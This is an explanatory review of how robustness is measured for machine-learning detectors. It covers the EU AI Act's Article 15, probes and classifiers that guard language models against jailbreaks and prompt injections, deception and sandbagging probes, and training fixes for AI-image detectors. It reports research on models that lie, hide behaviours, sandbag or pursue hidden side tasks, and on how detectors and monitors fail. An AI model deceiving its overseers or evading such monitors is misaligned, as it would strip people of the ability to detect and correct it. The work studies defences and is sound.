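"Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" (Tsipras et al., 2019) analyzes a classification task with one strong feature, which matches the correct label with probability *p*, and many weak ones. It proves that any rule with an ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − *d* on this task has an accuracy under attack of at most *d* × *p*/(1 − *p*). With *p* = 0.95, a rule that is 99% accurate on ordinary data can be at most 19% accurate under attack.

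Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy Versus Robustness* that real images differ from the example, where a small shift can turn a typical member of one class into a typical member of the other. In the image collections they measured, images from different classes were much further apart than the usual attack limits. A rule that is accurate and robust must therefore exist for those images, and they blame the observed trade-off on current training methods. However, their argument does not show how to find such a rule from a limited number of examples.

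The results of Hesse and colleagues partly support both positions. Across their 326 models, the more accurate ones tended to resist attacks better, even after adjusting for their higher ordinary accuracy. But when they compared 11 models with versions trained against attacks, the trained versions had a lower average accuracy (74%, down from 82%) and kept a larger share of it under attack (52%, up from 12%). Better models can improve on both measures, but a developer who trains a given model against attacks should expect to lose accuracy with today's methods.

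### Choosing, paying for and misusing measures

Models can also do well on one measure and badly on another. The vision-language models in the Hesse study, which learn from images and text, kept all their accuracy on images in new styles, but their calibration error was more than seven times that of comparable standard models. One modern training recipe slightly raised average accuracy and greatly improved resistance to attacks, but relative accuracy on corrupted images fell from 0.50 to 0.06. This drop is so large that another team should repeat the measurement before anyone relies on it.

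A weighted average can settle such conflicts. Hesse and colleagues express each result as the number of standard deviations from the average model, then combine the nine values using weights that users can change. Such a score can hide a serious weakness. Their second-ranked model has about six times the calibration error of ResNet-50, which ranks 214th. Minimum standards like those Hyatt and Lee propose would prevent this, because a strength in one area couldn't compensate for a failure in another.

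A detector's intended use should determine the standards for evaluating it. *Beyond validation loss* (Delahunt, Mehanian and colleagues, 2026) reports that medical models performed better clinically when developers tuned them using measures based on clinical requirements. Developers usually use validation loss, which is calculated with the same error formula that guides training.

These tests add to computing costs. Testing 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths means running the model on the test set 75 more times, and a 100-step attack needs more than 100 times the computation of an ordinary prediction. Hyatt and Lee also expect robust models to be larger and more expensive to train. A developer can limit these costs by running the slowest tests only on the few models that pass the faster ones.

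Developers may also optimise for the new measure instead of the quality it stands for. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, warns in *Why Improving AI Reliability Metrics May Not Lead to Reliability* that better scores on reliability measures may not make a system reliable. For example, a developer can train on the same corruptions that the test uses and gain little protection against others.

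*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine published defences against adversarial attacks and found that seven worked largely by making gradients useless to the attacker. The models looked robust because standard attacks could no longer find input changes that cause errors, though such changes still existed. New attacks defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other partly. Developers can reduce the risk of such misleading results by keeping some corruptions, sources and attacks out of development and using them only for the final test.

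### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and which metrics they used to measure this. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those caused by their surroundings. Where appropriate, providers must also protect them against adversarial inputs and tampering with training data.

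These duties were due to start taking effect in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them, as the National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as certain uses in policing and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices. A disease detector could therefore fall under the later date, and a deepfake detector that police use to assess evidence under the earlier one. Many other deepfake and malware detectors are probably not high-risk under the Act.

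Article 15 sets no minimum scores and does not prescribe particular measures, although it tells the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Providers will have to choose measures that match the ways their own systems could fail:

| Measure | Failure it reveals | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy | Poor results for one group behind a good average | Text detectors that flag non-native writers' essays |
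| Accuracy under corruption | Reliance on details that ordinary processing changes | Image detectors that flag blurred photographs |
| Time-ordered testing | Decline as new kinds of input appear | Android malware detectors tested on later apps |
| True positive rate at a low false positive rate | Few detections at a tolerable rate of false alarms | Detector B, with an AUC of 0.75 and no detections |
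| Expected calibration error | Confidence that does not match accuracy | A detector that is 99% confident and 60% correct |
| FPR95 | Failure to recognise unfamiliar inputs | A face recognition system that confidently names an object |
| Adversarial accuracy | Small deliberate changes that reverse the verdict | Swin-L's fall from 79.7% to 62.3% |
| ObAlEx and object focus | Correct answers based on the background | Birds classified by the land or water behind them |

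## Do detectors that guard language models show the same gap?

In most tests so far, detectors of attacks on language models and detectors of lies by those models score close to perfect on familiar data but lose much of that accuracy on data from another source. Some recent lie detectors have done much better in new settings, but researchers have not yet established why.

### Text classifiers and probes

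Companies use detectors to catch malicious input before a language model acts on it and to catch misbehaviour by the model itself, such as lying to users. Malicious input includes requests for harmful material, jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training) and prompt injections (instructions aimed at the model). An indirect injection hides these instructions in material the model reads for its user, such as an email or web page.

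A text classifier, such as Meta's PromptGuard 2 (a small network) or LlamaGuard (a language model with eight billion parameters), takes the text itself as input. It can guard any language model, but the operator has to run it as a second system.

A probe reads the language model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. In Llama-3.1-8B, each layer represents each token (a word or part of one) with 4,096 numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and turns the total into a probability:

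P(malicious) = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆ + b)

Here *h* stands for the activations, *w* for the weights and *b* for a constant, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A probe needs very little extra computation because the language model computes the activations anyway. It might also detect things that the text doesn't reveal, such as whether the model represents its own statement as false. But only someone with access to the model's internals can use a probe.

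### Leaving out a whole dataset

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested probes for malicious input on 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The probes read activations from four language models at the end of the user's message.

Fomin first used cross-validation, which splits the pooled prompts at random into five parts and tests on each part in turn, so every dataset appears in both the training and the test data. Leave-one-dataset-out testing, which *Latent Undertow* used, prevents this by testing each probe on a dataset absent from its training data. Fomin merged one very small dataset with a similar one, which left 17 rounds.

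| Language model | AUC in cross-validation | AUC with the tested dataset left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The last gap is the paper's figure, although the rounded AUCs would give 16.9.)

For Llama-3.1-8B, the chance that a random harmless prompt scores above a random attack rose from 1 in 250 to about 1 in 11. The AUC on an ordinary held-out test set was 0.997, so that test did not reveal the problem.

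The losses varied widely between datasets. At a threshold of 0.5, the Llama probe wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the business emails in the Enron dataset when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17% when it did not. On SafeGuard, which mixes attacks with harmless prompts, accuracy fell by only about one point. The losses also depended on the language model. With InjecAgent left out of training, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B detected 99% of that dataset's injections, while the one on Qwen-3.5-2B detected none.

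Part of the fall in AUC may come from how the test combines scores. Each model's AUC pools the scores of 17 separately trained probes, and a score of 0.3 from one probe may not mean the same as 0.3 from another. The best threshold for the Llama probes ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. Within single datasets that contain both classes, the AUC ranged from 0.655 to 0.994, so the probes also ranked examples poorly on some datasets.

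### When the source gives away the label

Six of the 17 datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts. In Mosscap, a collection of attempts to extract a password, every prompt has the label "malicious" and follows the same system message, which tells the model to keep the password secret. A probe can therefore label these prompts correctly just by recognising the system message. Such a probe would also label a harmless question after the same message as malicious.

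By the paper's counts, a program given only the dataset each prompt came from would be right about 90% of the time if it always chose that dataset's more common label. A classifier trained to identify the dataset from the activations was right for 89% of prompts, compared with about 6% for guessing.

This shortcut can't explain the whole gap, which was still 12.5 points of accuracy on the five datasets with a substantial share of both classes. In those datasets, a prompt's source doesn't reveal its label, but the attacks and harmless prompts within one dataset may still differ in ways that have nothing to do with attacks in general. For instance, if someone wrote all the attacks from a few templates and took the harmless prompts from a question-and-answer site, a probe could learn the templates. Datasets may also define "malicious" differently, so a probe trained on some of them would apply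 the wrong definition to another. Fomin does not separate these causes.

### The retention score

To find out which evidence depended on particular datasets, Fomin trained another probe on the output of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that converts the activations into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. For Llama-3.1-8B, the list has 131,072 entries, called features, of which about 47 are nonzero at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept, such as role-play, whereas a single activation often responds to several unrelated concepts.

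The retention score of feature *j* is the lowest ratio of its weight with a dataset left out to its weight with all of them included:

r_j = min over datasets *i* of ( w_j without dataset *i* / w_j with all datasets )

Here are two imaginary features in a benchmark with three datasets:

| Dataset left out | Weight of feature A | Ratio | Weight of feature B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | | 2.0 | |
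| Business emails | 3.8 | 0.95 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| Password attacks | 0.4 | 0.10 | 1.9 | 0.95 |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 4.2 | 1.05 | 1.7 | 0.85 |

Feature A has a retention score of 0.10 because it loses nearly all its weight without the password attacks. Feature B scores 0.85 and is useful whichever dataset is missing. A negative score would mean the feature had switched from evidence of an attack to evidence against one.

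Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its score was below 0.5. By that rule, 28% of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B, and 44% on Gemma-3-27B. The Llama figure depends heavily on the cut-off, falling to 14% at 0.3 and rising to 56% at 0.7.

A feature can also score low without being a true shortcut. Mosscap accounted for six of the 14 shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B, more than any other dataset, but it is almost the only source of password attacks. A feature that correctly recognised these attacks would also lose its weight if Mosscap were removed.

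Removing all 14 shortcut features lowered the probe's average AUC on the mixed datasets only from 0.867 to 0.866, presumably because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that these particular features cause the gap.

### Seven attempts to close the gap

Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none came close to closing the gap. Their effects on the overall leave-one-dataset-out result ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7, which came from deleting the shortcut features on Gemma-3-27B. Giving more weight to small datasets or balancing the types of attack made results slightly worse. Training the probe to hide which dataset a prompt came from gained 0.4 points overall, but the effect on individual datasets was erratic.

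The worst result came from deleting the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. Accuracy rose by 21 points on one collection of injections and fell by 34 points on another. Deleting 16 random directions had almost no effect. Deleting the directions that identify a dataset therefore seems to remove some of the evidence about attacks too. Fomin did not tune the remedies exhaustively, so a better version of one might still work.

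The study is a workshop paper whose only author, Fomin, works at Zenity, a security company with a commercial interest in the shortcomings of existing defences. Its results also depend on which datasets Fomin chose. Real prompts may be more or less similar to the training data than an omitted dataset is. The code is public, so other teams can repeat the test with different datasets.

### Do text classifiers do better?

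Fomin also ran several existing text classifiers on the same prompts. The table compares two of them with the Llama probe, with the probe's threshold set to give the same rate of false alarms on harmless datasets. The other columns show the share of attacks each detector caught.

| Detector | False alarms | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injections | Password attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
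| PromptGuard 2 | 0.4% | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 100.0% |
| Probe | 0.4% | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% | 11.5% |
| LlamaGuard | 3.0% | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 15.2% |
| Probe | 3.0% | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% | 54.1% |

PromptGuard 2 caught more indirect injections than the probe at the same false alarm rate, although the paper's summary says the probe did better. The probe's advantage over LlamaGuard is clearer, except on the harmful requests LlamaGuard was designed to catch.

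These figures show that a good result on one type of attack is a poor predictor of results on another. Two classifiers designed specifically for prompt injection failed in opposite ways. ProtectAI's flagged 4% of harmless prompts but caught only 8% of the indirect injections, while Deepset's caught nearly all of the indirect injections but flagged 82% of the harmless prompts. The figures don't show how much accuracy a text classifier loses on new data, because the developers each used their own training data, some of which may overlap with the test.

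A general-purpose language model can also be used as the classifier, but its results depend on the wording of its instructions. Llama-3.1-8B caught 11% of indirect injections with a plain instruction and 93% when asked to act as a security analyst. With the analyst instruction, it also flagged 91% of the harmless emails in BIPIA, one of the injection datasets.

### Suspicious words in harmless prompts

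In many injections, the attacker tells a model to "ignore" its earlier instructions, so a classifier can learn to treat the word itself as a sign of attack. *InjecGuard* (2024) calls the resulting false alarms over-defense. In its tests, ProtectAI's classifier and the first Prompt-Guard both flagged a harmless sentence that contained "ignore". The paper also introduced NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that each contain one, two or three such trigger words.

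Newer classifiers wrongly flag fewer of these prompts, though some still flag more as the number of trigger words increases. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that the Granite guard model's false alarm rate rose from 1.8% with one trigger word to 10.6% with three. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from zero to 3.5%, and Llama Guard 4's from zero to 2.7%. The paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard, had no false alarms. However, the published counts imply only 113 prompts in each group, so a model with no false alarms in a group could still have a true rate of up to 2.6%.

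XSTest does the same for words associated with harm, using harmless prompts such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that its guard model, Arbiter, wrongly flagged 4.8% of these harmless prompts. Its F1 score on XSTest was 0.96, so it also caught most of the harmful prompts.

### Probes for lies

Detecting a lie differs from detecting an attack because the text of a lie may contain no evidence that it is false. The same denial of a hidden goal can be true from one model and false from another. Researchers hope to distinguish the two cases using the models' activations.

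Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, reported some of the best early results. They trained probes on models instructed to be honest or deceptive, then tested the probes in situations where nobody had told the model to lie. In one test, a model plays a stock trader who acts on an inside tip and must then answer a manager's questions about the trade. The highest reported AUC was 0.999, and in the headline result, the probes caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with a false positive rate of 1%.

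Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. Correcting it lowered the second figure, the detection rate, to 73% but did not affect the AUC.

Kretschmar and colleagues (2025) built Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers from open-weight language models in several settings. Existing detectors did little better than guessing in many of these settings, especially where the transcript alone did not show that the model was lying.

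### Four tests on unfamiliar lies

Later studies have measured how much worse detectors perform on kinds of lies they weren't trained on. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained probes on a part of Liars' Bench in which models follow instructions to give false answers. They then tested the probes on other kinds of lies, such as a model denying that it knows something when a user announces a harmful purpose.

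*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) trained probes on one of three collections and tested them on the other two. The collections were false answers to factual questions, deceptive role-play, and statements that contradict a model's own beliefs. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned whole language models to say whether an answer was a lie, training on half of the lie types and testing on the rest. Cooney and colleagues compared lies that a prompt asks for with lies told by 13 models they had fine-tuned to have a hidden behavior and deny it.

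| Study | Measure | Familiar lies | Unfamiliar lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues | AUC | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Kumar, largest model | AUC | 1.00 | 0.15–0.77 |
| Hopkins and colleagues | AUC | 0.95 | 0.70–0.75 |
| Cooney and colleagues, detectors that do not read the reasoning | Balanced accuracy | 0.81–0.85 | 0.50–0.65 |

An AUC of 0.15 is worse than guessing, because the probe usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than the lies. More training examples of the same kind did not solve the problem. In the study by Goyal and colleagues, scores on unfamiliar lies held steady up to about 560 training examples and then declined on average, while scores on familiar lies kept rising.

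Different kinds of deception may need different detectors. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that a single universal probe improved the AUC by 0.032, whereas choosing the best probe for each kind of deception could improve it by 0.108. The larger figure comes from choosing the probes after seeing the results, so a company that did not know which kind of deception to expect would probably gain less.

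Lie detectors that read text can also learn to recognize its source, much as Fomin's probes could learn which dataset a prompt came from. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested a detector of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. It caught 89% of cases when the test mixed answers from different models, but only 2% when the honest and deceptive answers came from the same model, because it had learned which model wrote the text.

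### Wider training data

The most encouraging results come from FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 kinds of situation. Half of the transcripts contained a statement that the model should know to be false. The researchers then tested the probes on agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), some of which had instructions to pursue a hidden side task. After each step, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probes' scores for the answers "yes" and "no".

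On two benchmarks of this kind, the probes' best AUCs were 0.987 and 0.980. The best language-model monitors that saw the agents' actions but not their reasoning scored 0.977 and 0.976. At a false positive rate of 1%, a probe on one large agent caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a language-model monitor did. Performance kept improving with more training data, up to the full training set.

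Those detection rates are somewhat optimistic because the researchers set each threshold on the test data. On the benchmark with longer episodes, they also had to ask directly about a "hidden side task" to avoid false alarms. A company would not always know which question to ask, and the researchers acknowledge that false positives could be a problem in real use.

The team also tested the probes on seven of the fine-tuned models from Cooney and colleagues and one of its own. The probes reached AUCs above 0.90 on five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 on two, and 0.63 on the other. These results look much better than those in the table, but AUC, unlike balanced accuracy, does not test the threshold, and the team kept only the clearest lies and honest denials. A simpler method, which compared how likely the model was to admit or deny lying when asked, did about as well, with a median AUC of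 0.913 against 0.908 for the probes.

Variety in the training data may explain some of the success, but the evidence conflicts. Hopkins and colleagues found that training their detectors on several kinds of lie did not help them detect new kinds. Kumar found a large benefit for a narrower problem, changes in the style of a model's answers. When models answered in the style of a pirate, a poet or a robot, probes on the largest model dropped to chance. After training on four such styles, they reached an average AUC of 0.98 on four others. *Rift* (2026) claims that a probe built on one family of language models can detect deception in other families and across languages.

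### Was it really a lie?

All of these scores depend on labels that may be wrong. Anyone can check that a statement is false, but a lie also requires the model to believe otherwise. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe three ways in which a false statement may not be deliberate deception:

- **A trained reflex.** Developers may have trained the model to give a wrong answer to a certain cue, without any plan to mislead.
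- **Role-play.** In the insider-trading test, the model plays a trading bot in an invented company. It may be writing a character's lines and not trying to fool the real user.
- **A changed belief.** When the researchers told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it kept to that identity under questioning. It may have taken the claim as true.

In another of their examples, a user told Gemma 3 that the correct answer to a biology question would help build a weapon, and asked for a single-letter answer. Gemma 3 gave a wrong letter, then added that this was a deliberate attempt to disrupt the user's plan. In a dataset labeled by the letter alone, this would count as a lie, although the model had told the user what it was doing.

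Such cases are common enough to affect the scores. When Hopkins and colleagues had a second model review their labels, about 25% changed. In one of Kumar's collections, 29–41% of the answers labelled deceptive may have been truthful, because the model had answered correctly despite an instruction to lie. The probes scored these answers as highly as real lies, so they may have detected the instruction.

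Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing lies that are easier to verify. Hollinsworth and colleagues mostly used statements that contradict something earlier in the same transcript, such as the result of a tool call, and estimate that fewer than 1% of their labels are wrong. Cooney and colleagues kept only models whose written reasoning showed the hidden belief. That choice leaves out models that deceive without writing down their reasons. It also favours detectors that read the reasoning, which may be partly why one such detector still reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the fine-tuned models.

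### Probes in production

AI companies have begun to adapt probes for commercial use. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) as a production system that combines activations from several layers and scores text as the model processes it. There is still little public evidence about how such systems perform on real traffic.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes perform poorly on long inputs and on conversations with many turns, both of which ordinary users produce without trying to evade detection. Length alone could weaken a probe that averages over its input, because a 100-token injection makes up half of the average in a 200-token prompt but only 0.1% in a 100,000-token document. A benchmark of short prompts would not reveal this weakness.

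## Which changes to data and training narrow the gap?

For detectors of AI-generated images, the largest well-supported gains have come from better training data. Changing the training objective can also help a lot, but usually only when developers know which shortcut the detector uses and have examples that contradict it. Some reported gains are doubtful because the same shortcut works on both the new training data and the new test, so a detector can score higher by learning that shortcut better.

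### Pairing photographs with generated copies

If photographs and generated images differ in subject, size or file format, a detector can learn those differences. In *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection*, Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues (2024) remove many of these differences by making the generated images from the photographs. Their method, B-Free, uses the generator Stable Diffusion 2.1 to regenerate a photograph with the same content, and the copy carries traces of the generator. B-Free also makes versions in which the generator replaces one object, and restores the original background in some of them.

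The team trained the same network on different versions of the data and averaged the results over ten test sets:

| Generated training images | AUC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Made from text descriptions of the photographs | 0.935 | 61.9% |
| Regenerated copies | 0.947 | 81.4% |
| Copies, plus versions with a replaced object | 0.980 | 92.2% |
| Full method, with more replacements and distortions | 0.993 | 96.4% |

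The AUC column shows that the first detector already ranked most generated images above photographs, but its scores were on the wrong side of the 0.5 threshold. Much of the gain in accuracy came from correcting that.

Guillaro and colleagues compared the versions on these ten test sets, so they may have tuned the final recipe to those sets. On three other collections, B-Free reached 89%, 86% and 96%, an average of 90%. The next-best detector averaged 84% but beat B-Free on one of the three. The team also retrained an existing detector, RINE, on the new data without changing its design, which raised its balanced accuracy from 65% to 83%.

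B-Free also stayed accurate on images that had circulated online. On 1,400 copies of real and fake images that went viral, its accuracy was still around 92% many days after the first post, when most competing detectors were below 70%. But all its generated training images came from one generator, and the team expects the detector to fail on images from future generators that work in a completely different way.

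### Matching the fine detail

A regenerated copy can still differ from its photograph in a way that has little to do with AI. Most photographs online are JPEG files, which have lost some fine detail, and a generator's autoencoder tends to put fine detail back. A detector can then learn that sharper images are fake. Chen, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable*, correct this in three steps:

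1. Pass the photograph through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder to make a copy.
2. Replace the finest detail in the copy with the finest detail from the photograph.
3. Blend the copy with the photograph in a random proportion. If a pixel has the value 100 in the photograph and 110 in the copy, a blend with 20% of the photograph gives 108.

The detector learns to label the result as generated. To measure the effect of steps 2 and 3, the team trained the same network with and without them:

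| Test set | Autoencoder copies only | With Dual Data Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| GenImage, with matched compression | 86.2% | 95.5% |
| Synthbuster | 85.2% | 94.6% |
| DRCT-2M | 95.8% | 97.4% |
| Chameleon | 62.8% | 74.3% |

DRCT-2M is the weakest of these tests because its photographs come from the same collection as the training photographs, while the other three tests use different photographs. A shortcut based on content or image size is also unlikely to explain the gains, since neither could help the detector tell apart the two images in a training pair.

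A shared shortcut such as file format can greatly affect a detector's measured accuracy. *Look Closer* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) and *FAIR* (Haque, Murshed and colleagues, 2026) both list 86.9% accuracy on GenImage for AIDE, an existing detector. When Chen and colleagues compressed GenImage's generated images to match its photographs, AIDE scored 61.2%. Guillaro and colleagues made a similar correction on a smaller sample and measured 60.2%. Compression can also erase genuine traces of generation, but the detector trained with Dual Data Alignment scored 95.5% on the compressed images, so plenty of usable evidence must have survived.

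Chen and colleagues argue that B-Free leaves a similar shortcut, because its photographs are JPEG files and its copies are not. B-Free does not seem to rely heavily on this difference. If it did, it would flag uncompressed photographs as fake, but its balanced accuracy was 96% to 100% on the five Synthbuster generators the team tested, and every image in that collection is uncompressed.

Li and colleagues point out that neither method can remove a shortcut nobody has thought of. Dual Data Alignment also trains the detector to label any photograph that has passed through an autoencoder as fake, which is why the detector flagged 94% of such photographs in the inpainting study described earlier, even though nobody had edited them.

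### Minimising the worst group's loss

A hospital can't easily make a matched healthy copy of every diseased X-ray. When developers can't rebuild the data, they can change what training rewards. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, the measure of error that guides training. Worst-group training divides the examples into groups and minimises the highest average loss in any group:

minimise over models: max over groups *g* of (average loss in *g*)

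Suppose two models classify waterbirds and landbirds, and the background matches the type of bird in 95% of the training images. Model A relies mostly on the background, and Model B relies mostly on the bird. With error rates standing in for losses, the two criteria prefer different models:

| | Errors, matching background | Errors, other background | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
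| Model A | 1% | 60% | 3.95% | 60% |
| Model B | 6% | 10% | 6.2% | 10% |

Ordinary training selects A, and worst-group training selects B. Changing the mix of images can make ordinary training select B too. If *q* is the share of images with the other background, the average error is 1 + 59*q* percent for A and 6 + 4*q* percent for B, so B has the lower average error once *q* exceeds about 9%.

Sagawa and colleagues, whose bird photographs appeared earlier, tested worst-group training on three tasks. The hair-colour task has few blond men in its training data, and in the sentence task, words such as "never" usually indicate a contradiction. The table gives accuracy on the worst group in the test data:

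| Task | Ordinary training | Worst-group training, usual settings | Worst-group training, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of bird | 60.0% | 76.9% | 86.0% |
| Hair colour | 41.1% | 41.1% | 88.3% |
| Whether one sentence contradicts another | 65.7% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

With the usual settings, the networks memorised nearly every training example. This brought the training loss close to zero in every group and left almost nothing for worst-group training to improve. Stopping training early prevented this, as did a strong penalty on large weights in the two image tasks. Average accuracy was then one to four points lower than with ordinary training.

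The test groups were the same as the training groups, so these results don't show that the networks would handle a new kind of background. Worst-group training also requires a group label for every training example and some examples from each group. GenImage has no JPEG fakes or PNG photographs, so this method could not remove its file-format shortcut.

### Retraining only the last layer

A network may have learned the right feature and still give more weight to the shortcut. *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) proposes retraining only the final layer, which combines the features into an answer, on a small set with the same number of examples from each group.

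In the earlier example with two features, the detector relied on the shortcut because its weight was 3.89, against 2.20 for the intended feature. Retraining on a balanced set, where the shortcut matches the label only half the time, reduces the shortcut's weight to ln(0.5/0.5) = 0. The detector then relies on the intended feature and is right 90% of the time, regardless of how often the shortcut matches the label in real use.

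In the experiments, worst-group accuracy rose from about 75% to 93% on the bird photographs and from about 47% to 88% on hair colour. These results are similar to those of worst-group training, but they took much less computation and needed group labels for only a small set. As before, the test groups had also appeared in training.

The method can't recover a feature that the network never learned. Shah and colleagues' networks, for example, relied on digits and ignored the photographs. Guillaro and colleagues found a related limit. When they used their paired data to train only a final layer on top of a general-purpose image model, balanced accuracy was 68.5%, compared with 95.2% when they trained the whole network. The general-purpose model had never learned to detect generated images, so its features probably contained too little of the evidence needed to do so.

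Haque and colleagues also retrain only the final layer of a detector, but they need no group labels. During training, they add a description of how each image divides into rectangular regions. The description gives almost no information about whether the image is real, and they discard it before using the detector. They think adding it leads the final layer to learn a simpler rule.

On GenImage, the method raised AIDE from 86.9% to 91.0% and another detector, PatchCraft, from 82.4% to 90.4%. The training and test images came from GenImage, so the difference in file format may account for some of the gain. Results on other collections were mixed. AIDE gained 7 points on Fake2M and lost about 1 on AIGCDetect, while PatchCraft lost nearly 2 points on Fake2M.

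### Penalising the use of irrelevant regions

If developers know which part of an input is irrelevant, they can penalise a detector for responding to it. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) proposed this in a paper that is also called *Right for the Right Reasons*. In simplified form, their training objective is

total loss = prediction error + λ × Σ (*A*_i × gradient for feature *i*)²

*A*_i is 1 for features that someone has marked as irrelevant and 0 for the rest, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In one experiment, the shade of a grey square in the corner of each training image indicated which handwritten digit the image showed. In the test images, the shade was random. An ordinary network relied on the square and did badly, while the penalised network recovered most of the lost accuracy. The researchers had added the square themselves, so they knew where to apply the penalty.

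When nobody knows which parts of the input are irrelevant, the same researchers suggest training a series of models, each with a penalty on the regions that earlier ones used. This can produce several different rules, but a person still has to decide which one makes sense.

As described earlier, the gradient can be close to zero even when the square determines the answer, so the penalty doesn't always prevent the model from relying on the square. The method also can't target compression traces, because they are spread over the whole image, so no region can be marked as irrelevant.

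### A separate loss for every patch

Patch-wise supervision is meant to stop a detector from ignoring most of an image. Zhang and colleagues cut each image into small square patches and train the detector to classify each one separately. To classify a whole image, the detector averages the patch probabilities.

Suppose a generated image has two patches, with scores of +6 and −2, where a positive score means "generated". If training uses only the average score, +2, the loss is

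ln(1 + e^(−2)) ≈ 0.13

If each patch has its own loss, the average is

[ln(1 + e^(−6)) + ln(1 + e^2)] / 2 ≈ 1.06

Nearly all of the second figure comes from the misclassified patch. With the average score, one easy patch can hide that mistake. (The paper uses a variant of this loss that gives more weight to difficult examples.)

On GenImage, the Xception network averaged 79.4% accuracy with whole images, 95.2% with patch-wise supervision, and 80.2% with patches but a single loss on their average score. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they chose some versions of their models by performance on the test data and can't reconstruct how they chose others. They conclude that the results do not establish whether there is a gain or how large it is.

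The training and test images again share GenImage's difference in file format between real and generated images, and a small patch can carry compression traces as easily as a whole image. When the team shrank the images before cutting them into patches, the advantage of training Xception on patches rather than whole images fell from about 16 points to 6. Shrinking removes both compression traces and genuine generator traces, so we can't tell from this result which the detector had used.

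Patch-wise supervision did much worse on harder material. On Chameleon, the best version caught only 38% of the generated images, even though the team had chosen that version for its performance on Chameleon. On a different benchmark, JPEG compression lowered another version's accuracy from 93% to 81%. The method is also a poor fit for edited photographs, because it would label every patch as generated, including the untouched ones.

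### How well does ordinary training do?

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared ordinary training with many methods designed to help models handle new kinds of data. They used seven image collections, each containing several kinds of images, such as photographs, paintings and sketches. They left one kind out of training at a time and tested on it, and they tuned every method's settings to the same extent. On average, no method beat carefully tuned ordinary training by more than one percentage point.

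They attributed this to the poorly tuned baselines often used in earlier comparisons. They also argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, and that researchers should disclose when they have used test results to choose them. The problems with patch-wise supervision show that this is still an issue.

One of the methods they tested was worst-group training, with each kind of data as a group. Their result does not contradict the large gains that Sagawa and colleagues reported. Sagawa's team built its groups around a known shortcut and measured accuracy on the group where the shortcut failed, whereas dividing data into photographs and sketches does not necessarily isolate a shortcut. This explanation is consistent with Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues' finding that most popular robustness benchmarks do not seem to break the shortcuts they are meant to test. On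 such a benchmark, the benefit of removing a shortcut is unlikely to appear in the results.

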